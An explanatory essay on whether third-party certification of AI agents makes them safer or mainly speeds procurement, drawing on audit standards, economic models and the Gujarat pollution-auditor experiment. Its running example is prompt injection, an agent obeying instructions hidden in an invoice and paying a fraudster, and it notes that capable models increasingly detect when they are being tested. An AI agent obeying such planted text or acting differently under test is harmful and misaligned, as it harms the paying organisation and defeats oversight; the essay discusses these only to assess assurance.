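# Third-party AI certification: does it make systems safer or mainly speed up procurement?

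## What an AI certificate is and the two claims made for it

In third-party certification, an outside body examines an organisation or product and states in writing that it meets a published standard. Factories and hospitals have long bought such statements, and vendors of AI systems now buy them too. On 18 November 2026, BlackLine, which sells finance software, announced that its platform was the first of its kind to earn AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as matching payments to invoices.

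Suppose a finance director is choosing among several vendors of such agents. An agent could pay out real money by obeying an instruction that a fraudster hid in an invoice, and she has no good way to find out beforehand how often that would happen. Outsiders can't learn some of what she would like to know, such as how the vendor developed the product. The paper *AI Certification* (2021) calls qualities that only insiders know about "Potemkin attributes" and presents certificates as a remedy for this imbalance in information. If one vendor shows her a certificate, its value to her depends on what the certifier did before signing it.

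### Who does what

A standard-setter writes the requirements. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which does not certify anyone, so a vendor that calls itself "ISO certified" gives a slightly wrong impression. ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that independent, largely private certification bodies ("certifiers") issue certificates under their own names and are responsible for them. As the applicant, the vendor asks for a quotation, picks a certifier and pays it.

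An accreditation body in turn checks that the certifier is competent. It typically audits the certifier once a year and can withdraw its approval, according to *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* by DNV, itself a certifier. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026), by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, reports that six certifiers in Finland were accredited for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 in May 2025. A single international authority has been at the top of this system since January 2026, and BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes it as the successor to two older bodies. One of those, the International Accreditation Forum, pointed out in *What is certification?* (2021) that accreditation is voluntary in most countries. A certificate can therefore come from a body that nobody has checked,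 so the finance director would do well to find out whether the certifier is accredited before reading further.

The buyer usually has no contract with the certifier and keeps the risk. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, an American bank that hands work to a vendor remains as responsible for it as if its own staff did it. The guidance lets banks use certificates and audit reports, and suggests they check whether the scope (the products, sites, versions and controls a certificate covers) fits the activity they are buying. Özmen and colleagues note that the scope of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can range from one local office to a whole corporation. A vendor could hold a genuine certificate for its support office, and the buyer would learn nothing from it about the team that builds the AI agent.

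### How a management-system audit runs

The standards people most associate with certification are management-system standards, which specify how an organisation should run its processes but not how well its products must perform. ISO/IEC 27001 is one, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to organisations that develop or use AI.

Most of the work comes before any auditor arrives. The applicant compares its practice with the standard, writes the missing policies, assigns responsibilities and starts keeping records. For ISO/IEC 27001, the whole effort typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000, according to estimates that Özmen and colleagues collected from earlier research. The certifier then decides how long the audit should take. For ISO/IEC 42001, Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, starts from the number of employees who work on AI at any point from design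 to operation, then adjusts the time for factors such as sensitive uses and system complexity.

Certifiers of management systems have a standard of their own to follow, ISO/IEC 17021-1. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, lays out the sequence it requires:

1. In stage 1 the auditors review the applicant's documents and judge whether it is ready for the main audit.
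2. In stage 2 they visit the site and check whether the organisation does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch work and read records. ISOQAR's *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained*, a certifier's guide, puts this visit six to eight weeks after stage 1 and expects the system to have been running for at least three months.
3. The applicant corrects what the auditors found. It must close every major failure to meet the standard before it can have a certificate; for a minor one, a plan is enough.
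4. Somebody at the certifier who did not take part in the audit makes the decision. The certificate normally runs for three years.
5. The auditors return at least once in each calendar year for a surveillance audit, and in the third year for a fuller recertification audit.

Surveillance audits cover less than the first audit. For ISO/IEC 27001, auditors test the core management clauses each year but only a sample of the security controls, so the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compares these audits to snapshots.

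The IAS slides describe audit rules that affect how much a certificate can reveal. The certifier agrees the dates with the client in advance. It names the auditors early enough for the client to object to one of them, and a guide accompanies each auditor unless the two sides agree otherwise. The written report includes a disclaimer that the audit is based on sampling. Certifiers can visit at short notice or unannounced for three reasons: to investigate a complaint, to respond to a change, or to follow up on a client whose certificate they have suspended. These rules are reasonable for helping a willing organisation maintain good practices, but weak for catching one that wants to hide something.

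The sequence also doesn't require anyone to run the product. An auditor may well read the vendor's test results. The listed methods don't include rerunning the tests, though the list allows for other methods.

### Accountants' reports and tests of behaviour

The document an American software vendor is most likely to produce is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. It is an attestation report, meaning an accountant's signed opinion on a company's controls, rather than a certificate. Pierce (2026), an auditor, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that most companies selling software as a service are asked for one during the sales process.

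SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed at one point in time. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically 6 to 12 months, and most large customers insist on it, according to the Secure Controls Framework's *What is the difference between SOC 2 Type I and Type II?*. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance describes a Type II test in which the accountant takes a sample of people who left the company during the period and confirms that someone cut off their access and recorded it. This is evidence of what the company does in practice, and the report lists each test with its result, so readers can see what the accountant checked.

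However, the vendor has a large say in what the opinion covers. According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management describes its own system and asserts in writing that its controls give "reasonable assurance" of meeting the company's own service commitments, judged by the applicable criteria. The accountant then gives an opinion on that assertion. If the vendor relies on a subcontractor, management may leave the subcontractor's controls out of the description, which is called a carve-out. This matters a good deal for AI agents because many vendors build on a model that another company trained and runs.

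The criteria date from 2017, and their guidance was revised in 2022. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body that owns the criteria, proposed a new version with points on model monitoring, data poisoning and prompt manipulation, the technique used in the doctored invoice example. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the new version would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants could adopt it earlier. The AICPA has also joined the company behind AIUC-1 in offering a separate review of AI systems, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

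Under a performance standard, unlike the other two, a product passes or fails based on how it behaves when tested. In the doctored invoice example, an auditor of the management system would ask whether the vendor has listed hidden instructions among its risks and put somebody in charge of them. An accountant preparing a SOC 2 Type II report might pick twenty software updates from the past year and check that each went through the promised security review. A tester applying a performance standard would plant hidden instructions in five hundred invoices, feed them to the agent and count the payments.

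Only the tester's number comes close to what the finance director wants to know, and even it has limits. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI governance has concentrated on internal process when buyers need evidence of outcomes, and that most testing doesn't provide that evidence either. A test result describes a model under controlled conditions, but harm also depends on who uses the system and with what oversight. Models and their uses change after the test, and the most capable models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. Process audits have one advantage over tests, because a vendor with good habits may catch problems that arise later, while a test covers only the version the tester had.

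### Two claims, four combinations

People who recommend AI certificates make two claims for them. One is that certified systems are safer, meaning they cause fewer or smaller harms than uncertified ones. The other is that certificates lower transaction costs, the time and money that buyers and sellers spend checking each other and agreeing on terms.

Promoters of certification usually make both claims together. NSAI's sales page for ISO/IEC 42001 promises better management of AI risk and a competitive edge. The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hopes that independent checking will make AI both more responsible and more widely used. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) projects that an assurance industry worth about £1 billion in 2024 could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Accreditation bodies tend to emphasise lower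 costs. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives their principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", and ISO's *Conformity assessment* says shared standards spare exporters duplicate tests. Buyers have their own reasons to want certification. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a paper on managing vendor risk, American bank trade groups asked regulators to support certification efforts.

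Either claim can hold without the other. Ideally, both hold, so that certified vendors have fewer incidents and the finance director can skip two months of questionnaires because the certificate is evidence of a lower risk.

A certificate can also save her the same two months even if it gives her no information about the agent's safety. Suppose certified and uncertified agents fail equally often, but her company's purchasing policy asks for a certificate and the contract goes through once there is one. Her colleagues can defend the decision if something goes wrong, and the vendor closes the sale sooner. Both sides benefit unless the agent fails, for example by paying a fraudster. The purchasing department can't distinguish this case from one where the certificate is informative, so faster sales are not evidence of safety. According to *AI Certification*, a certificate narrows the gap in knowledge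 between seller and buyer when it accurately describes what it covers.

Certification can also make a product safer without speeding up procurement. For example, a vendor might find and fix a serious flaw while preparing for its audit, but its customers might not trust the certificate and still send their own 200-question forms. A certificate may also do neither, in which case the vendor has paid the certifier's fee and its customers probably pay part of it through the product's price.

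### Selection and treatment

"Certified systems are safer" can mean that certification makes systems safer, or only that vendors with safer systems tend to get certified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncertified vendors have 10 incidents a year per thousand customers and certified vendors have 6. Some or all of the gap may be a selection effect, meaning that careful vendors are more likely to apply and would have had fewer incidents anyway. The rest would be a treatment effect, meaning that the work of getting and keeping the certificate prevented incidents.

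Write U for the rate among uncertified vendors, C for the rate among certified ones, and C₀ for the rate that the certified vendors would have had if they had never sought a certificate. Then

U − C = (U − C₀) + (C₀ − C)

where the first bracket is the selection effect and the second is the treatment effect. The trouble is that nobody observes C₀. If it is 6, certification prevented nothing. If it is 9, certification prevented 3 incidents out of 9. It could even be 12, if the worse vendors are the keener applicants (adverse selection), and then certification halved their rate while a plain comparison shows a gap of only 4. For the same reason a study that finds no gap at all doesn't prove that certificates are useless.

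A selection effect and a treatment effect are both plausible. Özmen and colleagues looked at 97 Finnish technology firms, 35 of them certified to ISO/IEC 27001, and concluded that a certificate partly reflects capabilities the organisation has. That fits a selection effect, but they could not measure one because they worked from websites, annual reports and press releases and did not count incidents. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) suggests that companies may try harder to meet a standard if they can prove to customers who care that they meet it. This could produce a treatment effect, but it is a proposed mechanism and not yet a finding.

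Timing makes improvement and selection harder to distinguish. A vendor that spends a year fixing its processes in order to pass gets most of the benefit before it receives the certificate. A researcher who compares incidents just before and just after the issue date will miss that improvement and may attribute it to selection. The baseline therefore has to come from before the vendor began preparing.

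While the finance director is choosing among vendors, it doesn't matter much to her whether certification made vendors careful or only identified those that already were. She wants the agent with fewer incidents, so the certificate is useful to her if certified vendors have fewer. The difference matters once she has settled on a vendor and demands that it get certified. She is then paying for an improvement through the price, and she gets one only if certification has a treatment effect, meaning that it makes the vendor's agent safer.

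A policymaker who wants less harm is in that second position from the start. If the gap is entirely due to selection and a new law requires every vendor to hold a certificate, the vendors with 10 incidents will still have 10, and the director will have lost a way of telling vendors apart. Selection alone can reduce harm only by leading customers to leave worse vendors for better ones, and that works only while the worse vendors have no certificates. Even a proven treatment effect among volunteers might shrink under a mandate, because firms that apply only because the law requires it have less reason to do more than pass.

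## What economic models predict

The finance director can learn something from a certificate even if the audit behind it is weak, provided that unsafe vendors find it too expensive to get. Economists call this signalling. Let V be what a certificate is worth to the vendor that holds it, mainly contracts it would otherwise lose. Let c_S be what it costs a safe firm to obtain one and c_U what it costs an unsafe firm. Safe firms apply and unsafe firms stay away when

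c_S < V < c_U

Certification can cost a safe vendor less because it already has most of the controls that the standard requires. Suppose meeting the standard would cost a safe vendor another $100,000 and an unsafe vendor $600,000, and a certificate brings in $400,000. The safe vendor would gain $300,000 by applying and the unsafe one would lose $200,000, so whether a vendor applies indicates whether it is safe.

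Now suppose that large customers write the certificate into their purchasing rules and V rises to $1m. Both vendors apply. If the unsafe one really has to spend $600,000 on working controls, it becomes safer, which is a treatment effect, although the director can no longer use the certificate to tell the two apart. If it can get by with paperwork, all the information has to come from the audit. Let s be the share of applicants that are safe, a the rate at which safe applicants pass and b the rate at which unsafe ones pass. The share of safe firms among certificate holders is then

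sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

If 60% of applicants are safe and 95% of those pass, an audit that also passes 80% of unsafe applicants raises the safe share only slightly, from 60% of applicants to 64% of those certified. An audit that passes 20% of unsafe applicants raises it to 88%.

If customers start to demand a certificate and audits don't change, the incident rate among certified vendors should rise towards the industry average. If it doesn't, self-selection probably wasn't what made the certificate informative.

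Buyers can also draw conclusions from a vendor's lack of a certificate. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, describes the classic argument, known as unraveling. The best seller proves its quality to stand out, the second best then has the same reason to do so, and this continues until only the worst stays silent. The argument requires that proof is free, that sellers know their own quality and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. When proof costs money, only sellers above some level of quality provide it, so an uncertified AI vendor may be a decent small firm that can't justify the fee. A vendor may also not know how often its agent fails. Sellers who know they are bad can then stay silent and be mistaken for sellers who don't know their own quality (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024, *Certification Design with Common Values*).

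Who orders the test also matters. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a missing certificate is informative only when the seller could choose whether to buy one. If a buyer could have commissioned the test herself and didn't, she learns nothing from the missing certificate.

### What it takes to deter a sham

With $1m at stake, the cheapest route for a careless vendor is to write policies that nobody follows. Researchers call the result decoupling, meaning that a firm holds a certificate while its daily practice does not follow the standard. Suppose real controls cost R = $300,000 and paper ones F = $50,000. Let p be the probability that someone detects the sham and L the penalty on top of the lost contracts. A vendor with real controls ends up with V − R. A vendor that fakes them ends up, on average, with (1 − p)V − pL − F. Real controls pay at least as well when

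V − R ≥ (1 − p)V − pL − F

which simplifies to

p(V + L) ≥ R − F

The left-hand side is the faker's expected loss, and the right-hand side is the $250,000 that faking saves. With no penalty, p has to be at least 250,000 / 1,000,000, or 25%, but a $4m penalty lowers that minimum to 250,000 / 5,000,000, or 5%. A certifier can withdraw a certificate but normally cannot fine anyone, so a penalty of that size would have to come from a court, a regulator or the customer's contract.

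This calculation assumes that the vendor could install real controls and still make money. A vendor whose controls would cost more than $1m can't, so it chooses between faking and not applying. Faking then stops being profitable only when p(V + L) ≥ V − F, which requires a detection probability of 95% with no penalty and 19% with the $4m penalty. This is the separation condition again, since an unsafe firm's true cost of a certificate is F plus its expected losses. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), which studies AI agents that audit each other's claims, uses a condition closer to this one, because honest agents in its model don't win the prize. Its logic holds, although the two cost terms in the printed inequality have the wrong signs.

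If the certificate's value, V, doubles to $2m and there is no penalty, the threshold falls from 25% to 12.5% for the vendor that could comply, because it has more to lose, but rises from 95% to 97.5% for the vendor that couldn't. A purchasing rule that applies to the whole market raises V for both kinds of vendor.

A faked control is caught only if the auditor looks at it, recognises it as fake and reports it. If each step happens half the time, p is 12.5%, which is enough to deter the first vendor only if the $4m penalty applies. Longer and less predictable audits make the auditor more likely to look at the faked control, and a skilled auditor is more likely to recognise it. Whether the auditor reports it depends on what the certifier gains or loses from the report.

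The model also assumes that vendors make this calculation. Some decoupling probably comes from neglect, in firms that sincerely believe they follow their own policies. If shams remained just as common after a large rise in detection or penalties, neglect would be the better explanation, and helping firms comply might do more good than raising fines.

### A certifier without rivals

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied what a certifier would choose to reveal if it could learn the quality of every product. In his main model, a single certifier sets its fee and disclosure rule in advance. Sellers know their own quality and can't change it, and buyers draw correct conclusions from whatever they see. In a class of such markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it still captures a large share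 of the gains from trade.

A certificate could be expensive, nearly universal and commercially essential while buyers learn almost nothing from it. Suppose AI agents are worth anywhere from $0 to $100,000 to a buyer, spread evenly across that range. Without a certifier, buyers can't tell the agents apart, so every agent sells for the average, $50,000. Now a certifier offers a certificate to anyone who pays $50,000, and checks nothing. Buyers assume that any agent without a certificate is worthless and offer nothing for it, so every vendor except the very worst buys one. Certified agents still sell for $50,000, but all of that money goes to the certifier. Celik and Strausz (2026) work through a version of this case in *Informative Certification* and find that certification creates no value in it.

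Real certificates are often coarse. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) reports that organisations selling pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. This is weak evidence for Lizzeri's explanation, because a certifier that wants to inform the public may also prefer a coarse certificate. Asseyer and Weksler find that certifiers charge high fees for very precise certificates and fewer sellers buy them, so the market can end up with less information. In their examples, credit ratings, which have about twenty grades, cover only about half of American municipal bonds, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market.

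Failure rates and fees would be better evidence of whether Lizzeri's result fits a market than the coarseness of its certificates. The result would look wrong for a market in which a dominant certifier charged a flat fee, published detailed scores and turned away many applicants. The fee must be flat because a certifier whose fee varies with the result can reveal everything and earn the same profit, as *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows. With a flat fee, the certifier has to pool good and bad sellers to keep them all willing to pay.

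The assumption that sellers can't change their quality is the least realistic one for AI vendors. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) instead models sellers who choose how good to make their products. A certifier gives them more reason to invest in quality, though quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. The prediction that certificates contain almost no information applies to selection among sellers whose quality is fixed. For certification to improve products in these models, buyers must be able to learn something about quality.

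Celik and Strausz distinguish between getting sellers to reveal what they already know and running tests that produce new data, a distinction that matters a good deal for AI. In their model, a monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal everything they know by offering certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one each seller chose. But it limits testing, because good sellers gain most from an accurate test. If a cheap certificate included one, good sellers would switch to that certificate unless the certifier cut the price of its expensive one. In their worked example, the certifier runs no informative tests, even though testing is free.

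An AI vendor may not know how often its own agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice. Finding out requires adversarial testing, in which the tester tries to make the system fail. The model suggests that a dominant certifier would provide too little of this testing. If a dominant certifier included its hardest tests in its cheapest certificate, that would be good evidence against the model.

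### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but it also lets vendors choose who certifies them. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, model this choice in three stages. First, the owner of a product picks a certifier, knowing that some sympathise more with owners and others more with users. The certifier then studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement is more persuasive to users.

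Lerner and Tirole predict that owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. To illustrate the choice of certifier, suppose a tough certifier passes 50% of applicants and a lenient one passes 90%. An unknown start-up's customers want strong evidence, so passing brings it $1m of contracts from the tough certifier but only $300,000 from the lenient one. Its expected gains are $500,000 and $270,000, so it chooses the tough certifier. A well-known vendor whose customers need little convincing might earn $1m by passing with the tough certifier and $900,000 with the lenient one. Its expected gains are $500,000 and $810,000, so it chooses the lenient certifier.

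Users in this model know how tough each certifier is and discount accordingly, so nobody is deceived. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation makes matters worse for attractive ones. These results depend on users telling certifiers apart. If the finance director's purchasing policy accepts any accredited certificate, a pass is worth $1m wherever it comes from, and the start-up now expects $500,000 from the tough certifier and $900,000 from the lenient one. Both vendors go to the lenient one. The accreditation bodies' principle of "accepted everywhere" can therefore take away a strict certifier's commercial advantage, unless accreditation keeps lenient certifiers out.

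The model can be tested by checking whether customers pay more, or ask fewer questions of their own, when a certificate comes from a certifier known to be strict. If customers treat strict and lenient certifiers alike, Lerner and Tirole's reassuring conclusions don't apply, though their account of why vendors shop around for certifiers still does.

Shopping for a certifier can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest. Suppose an unsafe vendor has a 20% chance of passing any one audit, errors are independent and failed attempts stay secret. If the vendor tries up to three certifiers, its chance of getting a certificate is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Dranove and Jin report similar results from models in which each rating is unbiased but sellers show only the good ones, so the published ratings are too favourable.

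The natural remedy is to publish failed and abandoned applications, but AI vendors could then avoid tests whose results they would have to publish. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who must disclose whatever they find choose to find out less. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.

### When the client pays

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier never lies about what it found. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models credit rating agencies that can lie. These agencies grade bonds and similar investments and earn their fees from the issuers. An investment is good or bad with equal probability, and the agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. A bad rating would lower the investment's price, so issuers pay only for good ones. Some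 investors understand this conflict of interest, and others take ratings at face value. If the agency lied to give an investment a good rating and the investment defaults, the agency loses its future business.

In economic models, a rating agency inflates a rating when its fee is larger than the expected loss from damage to its reputation. A certifier in the same position can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose it earns $40,000 for passing a client that should fail, and would lose future business worth $500,000 if this came to light. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $25,000 and the certifier passes the client. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $50,000 and it reports honestly.

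Inflation should therefore be worse when failures are less likely to surface, when more buyers are trusting, and when the client is large or returns often. Bolton and colleagues note that rules restricting managers to well-rated investments can have the same effect as naive trust, and a purchasing policy that simply requires a certificate is much like such a rule.

In this model, total surplus is lower with two honest rating agencies than with one, because competition gives issuers more chances to publish only the flattering rating and overcharge trusting investors. Two honest agencies are still better than a single dishonest one. Lizzeri's model, in which certifiers can't lie and all buyers understand the incentives involved, is more favorable to competition. Which model fits AI certification better depends largely on how carefully buyers read certificates.

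The evidence from finance mostly supports the more pessimistic model. Bolton and colleagues cite one study which found that corporate bond ratings became less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, and another which found that agencies rated large issuers of complex products more favourably. Outside finance, Dranove and Jin cite evidence that American car-emissions testers may give favourable results to win repeat business. These findings are correlations from markets that differ from AI, but they point in the same direction.

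In the model, paying the agency upfront, whatever the result, removes its reason to inflate ratings, and requiring every rating to be published stops ratings shopping. Together, these rules give the best achievable outcome for a given quality of rating. However, an agency paid in advance has no reason to do careful work. If it can secretly choose its effort, its ratings will be no better than a coin toss, so Bolton and colleagues add that someone must oversee its methods.

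Upfront fees would probably do less for management-system certificates. A vendor may pay for the audit whether or not it passes, but the certifier also hopes to sell it two surveillance audits and a recertification, and a vendor that fails can take that business elsewhere. Changing who picks the certifier would address this incentive more directly. The theory would be doubtful if auditors chosen and paid by their clients reported as many violations as auditors without that tie. Economists made this comparison with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

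Reputation can discipline certifiers only if their ratings can sometimes be verified. Elamin, in *Believe Only What You See*, compares two versions of a repeated game between a rating agency and the users of its ratings. If nobody can ever verify a rating, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows. If there is any chance of verification, a sufficiently patient agency reports honestly. Bond defaults are public, but a customer whose AI agent paid a fraudster may prefer not to disclose it. Reputation may therefore discipline certifiers of AI systems less than it disciplines raters of ordinary bonds, unless vendors or customers have to report incidents.

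### Effort that moves to what the auditor checks

Even an honest and skilled auditor checks only part of what keeps a system safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied the equivalent problem in employment in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If parts of a job compete for an employee's time and only some are easy to measure, strongly rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. Their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to incentives.

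Suppose a vendor's security team prevents m incidents with each day of work that the auditor checks and u incidents with each day of work that the auditor doesn't check. Moving x days from unchecked to checked work changes the number of prevented incidents by x(m − u). If a day of tidying access records prevents 0.01 incidents and a day of attacking the vendor's own agent prevents 0.03, moving 20 days a month from the attacks to the records causes 0.4 extra incidents a month. The vendor is then less safe than before, even though its certificate is genuine and its controls are real. The result reverses if the checked work prevents more incidents than the unchecked work, or if the vendor hires new people to do the checked work.

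Dranove and Jin's survey contains examples of both outcomes. When the US government began publishing some measures of nursing-home quality, homes did not improve significantly on those measures and got worse on the unpublished ones, with no sign of extra staff or spending. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals became more selective about whom they operated on, and sicker patients in particular did worse. In Los Angeles, by contrast, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell 20% after restaurants had to display hygiene grades. One plausible reason for the difference is that hygiene inspectors look directly at the conditions that make diners ill, so a restaurant can't improve its grade by turning away customers who fall ill easily.

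Holmstrom and Milgrom's mechanism depends on tasks competing for time, but security tasks sometimes help each other. For example, a vendor that has to list every payment system its agent can reach will find it easier to decide where to attack the agent in its own tests. If vendors maintained or increased the work that certifiers don't check after they began preparing for certification, this kind of spillover would be a better explanation than diverted effort.

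## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a direct test of whether auditors go easy on clients who pick and pay them. In 2009, the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let four economists change who chose, paid and checked the auditors for a random half of several hundred factories. Because the half was random, a selection effect is unlikely to explain the differences that followed.

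In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered yearly audits of heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had safeguards much like those in certification. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their approval from the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

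These safeguards didn't make the reports reliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and hardly used them. Manufacturers sued to end the audits because nothing came of them. They lost in 2010, and the court demanded that the data not "collect dust in the archives of the office" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016).

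### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for these audits. Most were textile plants. The old rules continued at 240 of them, and the other 233 got a package of changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported.
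3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their staff came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

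If each visit independently has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the readings for ten visits has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every back-check.

The audits were still announced in both groups, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day. Only the auditors faced surprise visits. The experiment therefore can't show what unannounced plant audits would have achieved.

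Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checks found. An auditor who measures nothing apparently writes down a number slightly under the limit, which attracts no attention.

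Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the legal limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The finding that 29% of audits falsely reported readings as legal is based on this gap. The new rules cut the gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. At plants under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

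Across all auditors, readings under the new rules were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance, and this gap isn't explained by more honest firms signing up to work under those rules. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. In that comparison, the gap was 18 points.

This comparison matters for certification because accreditation bodies mostly examine a certifier's staff, procedures and competence. In Gujarat, audit firms with the same staff and competence reported differently depending on the rules they worked under. The evidence is weaker when the researchers also subtract each plant's back-check reading. The estimated improvement within firms is then about a quarter smaller than the overall one, with a p-value of 0.12, so it could be due to chance.

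### Why nobody can separate the four parts

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers judged their sample too small to test the parts separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone back-checks a few readings. If nobody back-checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee without doing more work, or share the fee with the plant. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

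Weaker evidence suggests that two parts of the new rules, checking auditors and paying them for accuracy, each contributed to the results. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped just as accuracy pay began, with no such jump at plants under the old rules. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check at one of them. The timing of accuracy pay and back-checks was not random, so something else may have contributed to these changes. Even so, the Gujarat evidence does not prove that central payment alone would fix certification.

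### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit report. Average pollution was lower under the new rules by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread of readings around their average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction.

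This is a treatment effect on actual harm, which is rare in research on auditing, but nearly all of it came from water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

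The dirtiest plants made almost all of the pollution cuts because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. An honest report therefore put the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties but was fairly harmless for a plant slightly over the limit. Without the regulator's power to punish, plants would have had little reason to respond to accurate audits.

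Two other experiments in Gujarat support this explanation. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to their funder, Duflo and colleagues describe a trial that doubled government inspections from two to four a year at randomly chosen plants. These plants received more citations, but in the preliminary analysis their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers interpret this as a sign that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

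The other experiment involved 344 factories in Surat, all of which had devices that measured their emissions continuously. A randomly chosen half joined a market where they needed permits for their emissions. According to J-PAL, these factories cut emissions by 20 to 30% compared with the rest. Since both halves had the same devices, the cut must have come from putting a price on the measured emissions.

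Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The estimate depends on uncertain values for the harm from pollution and leaves out some of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### What became of the reform

The regulator's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but changing a court-ordered scheme required the court's consent, and the new rules started only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. Random assignment was still in use in 2020, according to a notice summarised in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

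Gujarat did not keep the back-checks. J-PAL's announcement of the reform, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, promised that someone would double-check the auditors' work. Four years later, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and sending nobody to repeat the measurements, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded the study. The officials gave no reason, but the brief suggests a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

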